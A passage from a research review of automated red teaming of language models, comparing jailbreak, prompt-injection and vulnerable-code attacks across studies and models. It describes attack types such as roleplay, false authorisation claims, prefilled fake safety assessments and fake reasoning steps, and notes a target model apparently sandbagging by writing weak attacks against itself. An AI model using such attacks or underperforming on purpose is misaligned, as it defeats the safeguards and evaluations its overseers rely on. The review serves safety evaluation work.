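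Mo and colleagues also argue that RedCoder exposes deeper design flaws than other attacks, because CodeGuru often labelled its results with categories such as improper access control. The evidence for this is thin, because these categories are among the broadest in the CWE list and one specific flaw can carry several labels.

A separate version of the attacker was trained for malicious code, with GPT-4o as the judge. It succeeded on 84.4% of attempts against Llama-3-8B, 97.0% against CodeLlama and 98.4% against CodeGemma. An untrained Llama-3-8B instructed to attack within five turns succeeded on 37.8% to 45.1%. Both attackers use the same base model and can take several turns, so this comparison is better evidence that training and stored tactics help. However, GPT-4o also wrote the tasks, and the paper reports no check of GPT-4o's verdicts against human labels.

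The results support filters that read the whole conversation. Mo and colleagues tested a safety filter on three models, and when it checked each exchange separately, it barely changed how often RedCoder elicited vulnerable code. When the filter read the full history, RedCoder's success rate fell from 39.4% to 20.2% on CodeLlama and from 61.2% to 25.0% on CodeGemma, but only from 65.3% to 54.7% on Qwen. The researchers had trained that filter on conversations from the same project, so it may do less well against an unfamiliar attacker.

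### Attacking the finished program

A language model can also test code that another model has written. Le and colleagues measured how well four models could test CWEval programs written by GPT-5.4. The attacking model reads the task and the program, then writes probes, which are short scripts that run the program with hostile input. The model doesn't specify the correct result. FALCON runs the probes and judges the traces.

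These probes test the finished program, so they can't show whether a constraint or anything else in the prompt caused a flaw. In a constraint test, they would replace the judge. One model would write the constrained task, the target would write the program, and the probes would test it for flaws.

A probe can also produce false evidence, for example by replacing the function it is meant to attack or by itself leaking the secret. FALCON discards such probes, along with any whose trace doesn't show that the program caused the effect. In a separate experiment with coding agents, these checks rejected 11.4% of 24,515 probes.

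The table shows the share of the 119 tasks on which at least one probe exposed an apparent flaw.

| Attacking model | 1 probe | 2–5 probes | 5–10 probes | 10–20 probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 14.29% | 14.29% | 16.81% | 16.81% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.29% | 22.69% | 27.73% | 31.93% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.97% | 26.05% | 33.61% | 38.66% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.17% | 26.89% | 36.13% | 40.34% |

GPT-5.4, the strongest attacker, succeeded on 24 tasks with one probe and 48 with 10 to 20. Extra probes barely helped the smallest model, which also wrote far fewer than requested, averaging 4.5 per task at the largest setting compared with 14.7 for GPT-5.4. If each probe had an independent 20.17% chance of success, at least one of 14.7 probes would succeed on 96% of tasks. The actual rate is much lower, presumably because many of the programs have no flaw for a probe to find.

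Some of the increase may be false alarms. FALCON wrongly flagged 2.7% of safe traces in the earlier comparison. At that rate, 14.7 independent probes would flag about a third of safe programs. Errors on the same program probably tend to occur together, which would lower that share. But in the repair experiments, GPT-5.4's first attempts passed both the functional and the security tests on 74 of the 119 tasks, so at most 45 could have failed the security tests. The probes flagged 48 programs. If the two sets of programs were similar, some of the 48 are either false alarms or flaws that the benchmark's tests miss, and only a manual check could separate them.

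Le and colleagues also tested whether it helps to tell the attacker which weakness to look for. They gave GPT-5.4 the correct CWE type, a wrong one or none, and asked it for two to five probes.

| Hint | Tasks with an apparent flaw | CWE types targeted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.89% | 65 |
| Correct | 26.05% | 31 |
| Wrong | 16.81% | 31 |

The correct hint changed the total by one task, which could easily be chance, while a wrong hint lowered it by 12. GPT-5.4 could apparently work out the likely weaknesses from the task and the code, so a correct hint added little, while a wrong one used up probes that might have found something. Similarly, in Jailbreak-Zero, adding human strategies to a capable generator's instructions hardly changed its success. The ablation used only GPT-5.4 as the attacker, and a correct hint might help a weaker model more. A list of weaknesses can still ensure that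 every type gets some attempts, but a tester who assigns types to tasks at random will find fewer flaws.

### Flaws without any attack

Models often write vulnerable code even when nobody is trying to make them do so. Le and colleagues gave the CWEval tasks to several recent models in a single pass, with no repair. The totals here are sums of their per-language results.

| Model | Programs that passed both functional and security tests, of 119 |
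|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83 (70%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 (70%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 74 (62%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69 (58%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April version | 65 (55%) |
| GLM-5.1 | 58 (49%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46 (39%) |

Even the best models here failed on 30% of tasks, although some of those programs didn't work at all. A red team that reports a 35% failure rate under a constraint has therefore shown very little until it runs the same tasks without the constraint. The programming language also seems to matter. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 21 of 25 Python tasks but only 5 of 19 Go tasks, so a tester who changes the language along with the constraint may mistake the effect of the language for that of the constraint.

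Coding agents, which edit whole projects and run commands, do worse on security. The Amazon challenge also shifted to agents in its second year, with teams building them for multi-step projects, according to the University of Washington's *Amazon Nova AI Challenge returns with Nova Forge access for competing teams*. Le and colleagues tested four models on SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 changes to real Python projects, and averaged the results over three agent programs. Each task has its own limit on how many tests a passing solution may fail.

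| Model | Passed the functional standard | Passed the security standard | Passed the security standard, with FALCON's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 44.1% | 12.4% | 17.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.8% | 20.3% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 62.5% | 19.0% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, August version | 81.9% | 20.8% | 24.9% |

GPT-5.4 passed 78% of the individual security tests on average but met the security standard on only a fifth of the tasks. A single remaining vulnerability can be enough to fail a task or let an attacker in. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 13 points higher than GPT-5.4 on function but matched it on security, so developers can't assume that an agent that produces working software more often also produces safer software.

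FALCON's feedback added 3 to 5 points here, compared with about 25 on CWEval. Changes in the benchmark's own solutions average 172 lines, compared with 10 in CWEval. A probe can only reveal flaws that it triggers, so Le and colleagues take a clean result to mean only that no accepted probe found a violation within the limit on attempts.

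## Which mechanisms work best against current models?

No published study seems to have tested roleplay, false premises and code constraints on the same models. Their reported success rates aren't directly comparable, because they measure different kinds of failure on different models. Researchers have instead compared roleplay with other ways of presenting a harmful request. In most of these comparisons, success depends more on the target model than on the mechanism, although whether the attack adapts to the target's answers also matters a great deal.

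*JailNewsBench* (2026) compares five ways of getting a model to write fake news, including roleplay, a claimed override of the system's instructions, and context overload. The override tended to produce the most harmful fake news in most models. Context overload had a fairly high ASR but produced less harmful text, so a ranking by ASR alone would overrate it. The prompts ask for fake news outright, so they don't test whether a model accepts a false premise in a question.

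### Five strategies against fifteen closed models

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), published by the networking company Cisco, compares attack strategies on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts, 30,090 in all. The tests also included a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks across 1,456 conversations.

Cisco's summary of the study lists five families of multi-turn strategy. The table describes each and gives the highest and lowest rates, pooled over all 15 models.

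| Family | What the attacker does | Pooled ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Roleplay and persona adoption | Makes the request through a role | 29.89% (highest) |
| Contextual ambiguity | Leaves the meaning or purpose of the request unclear | In between |
| Refusal reframing | Puts a refused request another way | In between |
| Information decomposition | Splits the request into parts and puts the answers together | In between |
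| Gradual escalation | Starts with something mild and works up | 20.04% (lowest) |

Neither false premises nor code constraints are among the families, so of these three mechanisms, the study covers only roleplay.

Roleplay ranked first, but probably by a small margin. The 15 models' overall multi-turn rates average 27.5%. If every model and family received about the same number of attacks, the three middle families must average about 29%, less than a percentage point behind roleplay. The figures suggest that gradual escalation was weaker than the other families, but they give little sign that roleplay was stronger.

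Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning also have a large influence on the pooled rates. On the same assumption, they accounted for about 39% of all successful attacks. Ten of the 15 models had an overall rate below 25%.

### Why the target matters more than the label

Within each attack family, the gap between the most and least vulnerable models was between 79.51 and 89.25 percentage points, while the gap between the best and worst families was under 10 points. In this study, the target model would therefore be a far better predictor of an attack's success than the strategy.

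Three very weak targets, Gemini 3 Pro and the two versions of Grok, widen the gap between models. The other 12 models' overall rates range from 7.89% to 30.85%, and that 23-point gap is still more than twice the gap between the families.

Conley and Chang conclude that developers should measure and defend against each strategy separately, because the models differ so widely within each one. That doesn't quite follow, since the models could differ by 80 points even if each model's success rate were the same under all five strategies. The case for separate measurement depends on whether the same model is weak against one strategy and strong against another. Conley and Chang do report that even the more robust models varied between families, but the samples are small enough for chance to produce a good deal of variation.

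The totals allow a rough estimate of the number of attacks per model and family:

6,986 / (15 × 5) ≈ 93.

At an ASR of 20%, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 · √(0.2 · 0.8 / 93) ≈ 0.081,

or about 8 points either way. A measured 20% is therefore compatible with a true rate of roughly 12% to 28%. If a model's true rate were 12% under every family, chance alone would typically leave about 8 points between its highest and lowest results.

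The margin also assumes that the attacks are independent, but the study averaged 4.8 attacks per conversation. An attacker who finds a weakness may well use it again in the same conversation. In the worst case, all the attacks in a conversation belong to one family and succeed or fail together. The 93 attacks would then carry as much information as about 19 independent ones, and the margin would grow to 18 points. If each conversation mixed the families, the true margin would be closer to 8 points.

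The pooled comparison is more reliable because it has about 1,400 attacks per family. Roleplay and gradual escalation differ by 9.85 points, with a margin of error of about 3 points if the attacks are independent and about 7 in the worst case. The difference is probably real for these models and attacks.

The content of the request seems to have mattered more than the attacker's strategy. With results pooled across all the models, multi-turn attacks succeeded 3.70% of the time for bomb threats, the lowest rate, and 61.33% for murder, the highest. Each figure comes from at most 75 attacks, and picking the extremes from many small categories exaggerates the range, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 58 points. Conley and Chang warn that they deliberately chose difficult prompts in sensitive areas, so the gap may partly reflect how hard they made the prompts in each category.

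### Single-turn and multi-turn results

A model's single-turn score was a poor guide to its multi-turn score.

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
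| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 look almost equally safe on single prompts, but in multi-turn conversations attackers succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against Claude Opus 4.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did worse than Gemini 3 Pro on single prompts but had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate of all 15 models.

The changes don't isolate the effect of adding turns, because the two tests use different attacks. Giving an attacker more chances at the same request shouldn't lower the success rate by 26 points, as happened with Nova 2 Lite. The single-turn prompts must use something that this model handles badly and that the conversations rarely used. Among the single-turn techniques, an impersonation template called Imposter AI had the highest success rate, at 37.50%, followed by light paraphrasing at 29.21%.

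The two Grok rows make a cleaner comparison because only the reasoning setting changed. Turning reasoning on cut the multi-turn rate by 44.83 points, more than four times the gap between the best and worst families. A developer who tests one setting and ships the other could be badly misled. Reasoning may not help other models as much. In the earlier roleplay experiments, Qwen3-14B complied with around 90% of wrapped requests even with reasoning on.

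### How Cisco chose and scored the attacks

Cisco's researchers chose prompts that cover a broad range of attacks, favouring those with high success rates. The results therefore come from a hard test and don't measure how often ordinary users would get unsafe answers. The selection could also make some models look safer by comparison, if the prompts' high success rates came from tests on other models.

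Conley and Chang based their scores on the success labels in Cisco's data and didn't recheck them. They don't report the labels' error rate or the split between human and automated review. If the original judge was more lenient with roleplay than with gradual escalation, that could explain part of the 10-point gap.

Cisco also has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it sells a security product, AI Defense. Cisco argues in its summary that protection has to move outside the model, to measures such as runtime guardrails and monitoring. Chang is more measured in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, saying that guardrails reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. Cisco tested the models without a product's system prompt or content filters, so the results provide no evidence of how much such layers would help.

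### Cisco's reporting recommendations

Conley and Chang make three recommendations to organisations that release or deploy models:

1. Publish the ASR for each of the five strategy families with every release.
2. Hold a release for review if success rises by more than 3 points on any of the three weakest single-turn techniques or content types.
3. Review any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points.

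Publishing results by family would be useful, but 93 attacks per family are too few to track how a model changes between releases. Measuring an attack success rate of 20% to within 3 percentage points requires about 680 independent attacks per family.

The 3-point limit has a similar problem. Conley and Chang chose it because it exceeds the largest margin of error for any model's single-turn ASR, 2.11 points. That margin is for all 2,006 prompts, but a single technique covers only some of them. For a technique with 200 prompts and a 30% success rate, the margin is about 6 points, so the rule would often delay a model that hadn't changed.

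The third rule flags eight of the 15 models, including Nova 2 Lite. It would pass a model that failed 60% of each test, so it can show that a single-turn score is misleading but not that a model is safe. It would also need a limit on the multi-turn rate itself.

### Fixed templates and adaptive attacks

The label "roleplay" can cover different kinds of attack. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compares four attacks on three of Anthropic's newer models, using 7,826 harmful requests. PAIR and its branching version, TAP, revise their prompts in response to the target's answers. The persuasion attack rewrites each request once, using devices such as authority, roleplay and hypotheticals. The fourth attack applies six fixed transformations, including ciphers and a well-known style of roleplay jailbreak.

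| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR | 7.66% | 4.70% (partial run) | Not run |
| Persuasion, one attempt | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed transformations | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

The fixed transformations produced 80 confirmed successes in 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8. Even if all 80 came from the roleplay template, its success rate would be about 1%. The persuasion attack, which includes roleplay that a model writes for each request, did much better. A tester who tried only the roleplay template would conclude that roleplay no longer works on these models.

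Here the type of attack matters at least as much as the target. TAP succeeded 50 times as often as the fixed transformations on Opus 4.8, while its success rates on the three models differed by less than a factor of two. Part of TAP's advantage comes from Franco counting a whole search as one attempt, however many prompts it tries. PAIR, for example, could run 12 rounds in each of eight parallel streams. But successful searches usually needed only one or two rounds of revision, so the larger budget probably explains only part of the difference.

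Success rates varied between models much more with persuasion than with TAP, with an 18-fold difference between Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. On Fable 5.1, one persuasive rewrite worked almost as often as a full search. Franco attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer generator, so the two models' results aren't perfectly comparable. Success also depended on the kind of harm, and persuasion reached 45.6% on Fable 5.1 for requests about psychological manipulation.

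Franco's results also show what can happen when nobody rechecks the labels. During each attack, an automatic scorer flagged apparent successes. A panel of five language models from different companies then reviewed them, and a success counted only if at least four agreed. Readers can use the published confirmation rates to work out the result for Opus 4.8 from the first scorer alone.

| Attack on Opus 4.8 | ASR by the first scorer | ASR confirmed by the panel |
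|---|---|---|
| PAIR | About 49% | 7.66% |
| TAP | About 16% | 8.52% |
| Persuasion | About 5% | 3.00% |

PAIR's success rate was three times TAP's according to the first scorer, but slightly lower than TAP's after the panel reviewed the flagged answers. PAIR uses the scorer's feedback to revise its prompts, so it may have learned to elicit answers that the scorer wrongly flags. One panel member, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged only 20% of the flagged answers harmful, compared with 58% to 67% for the other four. When it judges an answer harmless, the other four must all judge it harmful for the answer to be confirmed, so the confirmed rates are rather conservative.

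### A model on which everything worked

Fixed jailbreaks still work very well on some models. The AI safety research organisation FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on requests about terrorism, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report in *Security Stress Test* that the model blocked every direct request, but all three jailbreaks succeeded almost every time.

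| Attack | Overall ASR | Time the attack took |
|---|---|---|
| A public jailbreak that simulates an unrestricted test mode | 100% | About 15 minutes |
| A false claim that the user has special authorisation | 99.6% | About 45 minutes |
| A fake safety assessment placed at the start of the model's answer | 99.6% | About 150 minutes |

The public jailbreak written for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on its successor. The fixed transformations in Franco's study had almost no effect on Opus 4.8. The two studies used different text, so this isn't a direct comparison, but a difference between nearly zero and 100% is hard to explain unless the target models differ greatly.

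Results on DeepSeek-V4-Pro can't be used to rank the mechanisms, because a difference of 0.4 points at the top of the scale isn't meaningful. The first attack needs access only to the user's prompt, the second also needs the system prompt, and the third needs both plus control over the start of the answer, which many products don't allow. Struppek and colleagues report that the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, which agrees with the small losses that Zhu and colleagues measured on the strongest Claude model.

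### Evidence from a prompt-injection competition

A public competition provides a further check, with human attackers and a different type of attack. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people to plant instructions in emails, web pages and code that an AI agent would read. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final answer, and 8,648 attempts did so.

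Success rates against the 13 models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 17-fold difference. The researchers used language models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies, 24 of which had success rates between 3.0% and 4.3%.

| Strategy | ASR |
|---|---|
| Fake reasoning steps (the most successful) | 4.3% |
| Simulation, game or fiction | 3.7% |
| Impersonating an authority or the user | 3.4% |
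| Replacing the agent's persona | 3.3% |
| Redefining words so that a harmful action seems harmless | 1.9% |

These results fit Cisco's data, where success rates vary much less between strategies than between models. But the labelling makes the strategies look more alike than they are. Each attempt has four strategy labels on average, so one success raises the rates of several strategies at once. Participants also chose their own strategies and target models, so a weak strategy may look better than it is if people used it mainly on vulnerable models.

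The last strategy in the table is the closest to a false premise, because it involves telling the agent something untrue about what a word or setting means. Its low rate may not apply to misinformation, because these attacks were meant to trigger an action.

A specific attack could do far better than the average for its strategy. One person submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the whole interaction as a simulation with a control panel. Versions of this attack worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, though fictional framing as a whole succeeded only 3.7% of the time. A generator that writes average fictional framings could miss an attack like this one, so a low success rate for a mechanism is weak evidence that a model is safe from it.

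The best strategies also changed with the target and the task. Fake reasoning ranked in the top three for OpenAI's models, Anthropic's models and the open-weight models, but the other top strategies differed between the closed and open-weight models. Of the strategies that ranked in the top three for tool use, coding or computer use, only one did so for more than one of these tasks.

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model to see how well they transfer. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker target, succeeded on Opus 4.5. Rainbow Teaming had shown the same asymmetry between Llama 2-chat and Mistral.

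A model's ranking also depends on the type of attack, so a model that resists one type may not resist another. Gemini 3 Pro failed 73.35% of Cisco's multi-turn attacks but only 16% of the rerun injections, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Amazon's Nova models were among the easier targets for the injections, although Nova 2 Lite had the best multi-turn result in Cisco's test.

The competition also involved parties with a stake in the results. Anthropic, whose model did best, proposed it and advised on the design. But participants saw the models only under random names, so reputation is less likely to have influenced their efforts. Most models ran without extended reasoning, and the results may not hold with it on. In the reruns, 30% of attacks succeeded against the reasoning version of Kimi K2 and 35% against the version without reasoning, a much smaller difference than for Grok.

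### What OpenAI reports about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak results by risk area and number of attempts, but not by mechanism. One test uses a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, written by attacker models such as GPT-Red. Half of the prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI kept out of Astra's training. In the other test, an attacker adapts over several turns, and Astra passes at a given number of attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of those attempts.

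Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model. According to the system card, the fixed prompts were designed to beat earlier GPT models. If the cyber evaluations also used such prompts, some of the 32.5-point improvement comes from testing the older model on attacks tailored to models like it. Astra also did better than its predecessors in the adaptive test, which is better evidence because its attackers were unlike those used in training.

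OpenAI also reports a test on 1,810 attacks from later rounds of Gray Swan's prompt-injection competitions. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers would succeed at least once in an estimated 8.5% of cases against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's 8.5% and the 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 in the earlier competition don't show which model is safer, because the 0.5% is the share of all attempts that succeeded, while the 8.5% is the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts with selected attacks.

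## How far can one model be relied on to write attacks on another?

A low attack success rate (ASR) can mean that the target is safe or that the generator was too weak to break it. A developer can't begin to tell which without knowing something about the generator. OpenAI used attacker models to write the fixed prompts in its tests of GPT-6 Astra, so Astra's results depend partly on how good those attackers were. Chouldechova and colleagues ask when an ASR can count as a measurement of a system's safety, and when it can count as a measurement of an attack's strength.

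### Stronger models write better attacks

In the Jailbreak-Zero experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on nearly every behaviour when Gemma 3 27B wrote the prompts, but on fewer than a third when the weaker Vicuna 13B did. A developer who tested only with Vicuna's prompts would have thought Claude much safer than it was.

Researchers have tested the effect of capability more widely, using more than 500 pairs of generator and target models of different families and sizes. They applied four attack methods that imitate human red teamers to 50 behaviours from HarmBench and took the best of up to 25 attempts. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the generator.

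From these trends, the researchers derived a formula that predicts success from the capability gap, the difference in general ability between generator and target. The log-odds of success change linearly with the gap δ:

ln( ASR / (1 − ASR) ) = a + b · δ.

The constant a gives the log-odds of success when the two models are equally capable, and b gives how fast success changes with the gap. One way to express the gap is to convert each model's benchmark score to log-odds as well. If g and t are the scores of the generator and the target on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects, then

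δ = ln( g / (1 − g) ) − ln( t / (1 − t) ).

If a generator scores 0.62 and its target scores 0.80, the gap is 0.49 − 1.39, or −0.90. With illustrative values of a = 0 and b = 2, the log-odds of success are about −1.79, an ASR of 14%. The table repeats the calculation for other generators, and for a second imaginary target that is equally capable but has had much stronger safety training, so that a = −2.

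| Generator's score | ASR, ordinary target (a = 0) | ASR, well-defended target (a = −2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6% | 1% |
| 0.62 | 14% | 2% |
| 0.70 | 25% | 4% |
| 0.80 | 50% | 12% |
| 0.85 | 67% | 21% |

With these made-up constants, a weak generator succeeds in 14% of its attacks on the ordinary target, and a strong one succeeds in 12% of its attacks on the well-defended target. Although the rates are similar, the ordinary target would fail half the time against an attacker as capable as itself.

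### Where ability is a poor guide

Early Llama models are a known exception to the pattern because they resist attacks better than their ability would suggest. In the persona experiments of Park and colleagues, the LAA attack with no persona succeeded on 2% of requests against Llama-2-7B and on 90% against the newer and more capable Llama-3.1-8B. LAA works without a generator, but the comparison between targets is still valid. If a were the same for every target, the older model should have been easier to break. A model's resistance evidently depends on how much its developer trained it to refuse, as well as on how capable it is.

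Extra attempts can also make up for lower ability. Gemma 3 27B was probably less capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it could write 1,000 prompts for each behaviour. A formula fitted to the best of 25 attempts is little help in predicting the results of a search that large.

Special training is a third complication. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, reinforcement learning made Qwen3-8B a much better attacker on familiar goals, but its score on a general benchmark presumably changed little, so the benchmark alone would not have predicted the improvement. The gain on unfamiliar goals was much smaller, so general ability may still be the better guide when the test covers something new.

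In the study of the capability gap, attack success tracked the attacker's scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro more closely than its scores on science and engineering. Knowledge of psychology may help a model write a persuasive pretext, but this is a correlation, and the social-science scores may reflect some other skill that good attackers share. For code constraints, programming skill probably matters more.

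MMLU-Pro becomes less useful as models approach its maximum score. When the gap between two models is measured as a difference in log-odds, two percentage points near a score of 0.89 change it as much as five near 0.50. A few errors in the benchmark's answer key could therefore produce an apparent gap between two strong models.

### Telling a safe target from a weak generator

The most direct check is to attack the same target with several generators of increasing strength. If the success rate rises with stronger generators, the first low rate mostly reflected the weakness of the first generator. If it stays near zero, the developer has better evidence that the target resists this kind of attack. In the earlier tests of finished programs, where every attacker faced the same programs, the weakest exposed apparent flaws on 17% of tasks and the strongest on 40% with the largest allowance of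 probes.

Comparisons between versions of a target need the same care, as when Franco changed generators between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. A developer who upgrades the generator between two releases can avoid the problem by running both generators on both releases.

A tester can also run the generator on a target known to be weak. If the attacks fail there, something is wrong with the test, such as garbled prompts, a faulty judge or a generator that refuses to write attacks. If they succeed, that shows only that the test works, not that the generator is strong enough for a harder target. Rainbow Teaming's successful attacks on Mistral, for example, rarely worked on Llama 2-chat.

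Running more attempts with the same weak generator doesn't show whether a stronger one would succeed. After 10,000 failures, the statistical margin of error around the attack success rate (ASR) is very small, but the ASR still describes only what that generator can do. The margins of error in the previous section don't include the uncertainty about stronger generators.

These checks are harder to run when the target is the most capable model available. No stronger generator exists, so the tester has to give the generator other advantages, such as feedback, special training, more queries, or human help.

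### Training a generator that can keep up

OpenAI's GPT-Red is the largest published attempt to train one model to write attacks on others. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5, their strongest model at the time, and trained it with about as much computation as they use for reinforcement learning on a production model. Its opponents included earlier OpenAI models and GPT-5.5 itself.

They then compared GPT-Red with an ordinary GPT-5.5 on ten tasks that required tricking a coding agent into leaking data. Both generators could carry lessons from one attempt to the next and choose which task to attack. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks. Both started from the same weights, so the difference comes from GPT-Red's additional training. The experiment had only three runs per generator, and the target was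 based on GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model than either attacker.

How far a developer can rely on a generator also depends on the target it trains against. Wallace and colleagues found that a generator trained against a single target often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When the target stayed fixed and only the generator trained, the generator did well against that target but worse against others. When both trained together, later versions of the generator did better against nearly every version of the target, old or new.

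In another test, the researchers trained a generator against nine fixed targets, then replayed the attacks it had found for one target on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which the researchers see as a sign that the generator had learned to look for each target's own weaknesses. A stored set of these prompts could therefore make a new target look safe, because the generator wrote them for other targets.

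A trained generator may also find ways to succeed that no real attacker could use, such as changing a part of the conversation that an outsider can't reach. OpenAI checks each attack with programs and language models and gives no reward for invalid ones. For jailbreaks, it rejects prompts that don't resemble a plausible conversation, and prompts that already contain the harmful content and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation. Without filters like these, a rising attack success rate could partly reflect a generator that had learned to write invalid attacks.

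GPT-Red also seems steerable. Wallace and colleagues describe its behaviour as highly controllable when they give it a few examples or general guidance on strategy. But they judged this by reading its output, and they don't report how often its prompts used the intended strategy.

### When the generator refuses to write the attack

The safety training that makes a model refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse to write adversarial test prompts. Suppose a developer asks for 100 prompts, the generator refuses to write 30, and 7 of the remaining 70 succeed. The attack success rate (ASR) is 10% if the developer counts only the prompts sent, or 7% if they count all the prompts planned. With all 100 prompts, the ASR could have been anywhere from 7%, if the missing 30 had all failed, to 37%, if they had all succeeded.

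A generator will probably refuse more often when the harm is serious, which is where a developer most needs the test. Refusals may also distort comparisons between mechanisms, because a roleplay prompt usually contains an openly harmful request, whereas a coding task with an awkward constraint can look like ordinary work. If the generator refuses the most harmful roleplay prompts but writes all the coding tasks, the roleplay set will cover its subject less completely than the coding set. The developer should at least count refusals by risk category and mechanism, and record the refused tests as missing rather than failed.

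*The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) examines an extreme case, in which a model helps to attack itself. The paper splits automated red teaming of AI agents into working out why an attack failed and writing the next one. The target's criticism was more useful to an attacker than an outside model's, because its session still held the context in which the attack had failed. When the researchers asked it to turn its diagnosis into a new attack, it sometimes refused, and the attacks it did write were weaker.

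Among the designs compared, the overall success rate was highest when the target explained why an attempt failed and a separate attacker wrote the next one. The designs ranked in the same order in a further test with GPT-5.5. The result may not hold for models with other safety policies or for different agent software.

The weak attacks are harder to detect than the refusals, because a developer can count refusals, but a generator that writes a feeble prompt appears to have done its job. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* calls the weak attacks consistent with sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), but doesn't claim to have measured the model's intent. Safety training might also have made the model worse at this kind of writing, much as leading models played villains less convincingly than heroes. In either case, comparing the generator with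 another of similar ability on the same target would help to show whether its attacks are weak.

Researchers often remove a generator's refusals before using it, and OpenAI used an internal model without refusals for some of the GPT-Red experiments. Such a model writes the tests it would otherwise refuse to write, but it will also write attacks for anyone with access to it, so few developers outside the large companies may want to keep one. Removing refusals also limits what the capability-gap results show about ordinary models, because a capable generator that still has its refusals could do worse than its benchmark score predicts.

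### How people compare with models

On at least one test, current models match human attackers even without special training. Wallace and colleagues took scenarios from the prompt-injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed and replaced the human attacks with new ones that models wrote against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human participants on average when it had to write a single attack without trying it first. It did considerably better when it could test attacks on the target and revise them, and GPT-Red did best.

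The average participant may be easy to outperform, though. The competition's entrants averaged nearly 600 attempts each, and only about 3% of attempts succeeded. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns that open competitions attract beginners as well as experts, and that some people submit the same thing repeatedly, possibly with a script. Averaging over everyone can make human attackers look weaker than a skilled red team would be. A developer deciding whether to hire experts would learn more from a comparison with the best few entrants.

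Attempts also take very different amounts of time and money. An automated method may make orders of magnitude more attempts than a person, as *The Attacker Moves Second* points out, and a lower success rate per attempt doesn't make it worse if it finds more failures in the same time. A fair comparison might give each side the same time or money and count the distinct failures found, but the GPT-Red comparison does neither.

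*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares the methods that users chose on Crucible, a platform for AI hacking challenges. Each case is one user working on one challenge.

| Approach | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Manual only | 47.6% |
| Any automation (347 cases) | 69.5% |
| Automation combined with manual work (187 cases) | 63.1% |
| Automation only (160 cases) | 76.9% |

Automation predicted success better than the type of attack did, which resembles the weak effect of strategy in the previous section. But only 3% to 5% of users automated anything, and they were probably more skilled than the rest, which may explain some of the 22-point difference. The success rate for combined approaches may be lower because people turned to scripts only after failing a hard challenge by hand. Automation also doesn't necessarily involve a generator in the sense used here, since a simple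 script can submit hundreds of guesses.

AutoRedTeamer offers a more controlled comparison of human and model ideas. Against Llama-3.1-70B, Zhou and colleagues got an ASR of 78% with only the attacks proposed by the language-model agent and 75% with only those devised by people. On 240 requests, a 3-point difference could easily be due to chance. The full library did slightly better than either set alone, so the two seem to complement each other a little. The agent's proposals also build on published research, so they aren't entirely its own.

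### What people find that a search may miss

Success rates can't show whether people and models find the same weaknesses. In their own comparison, OpenAI's researchers caution that people may find new scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't try.

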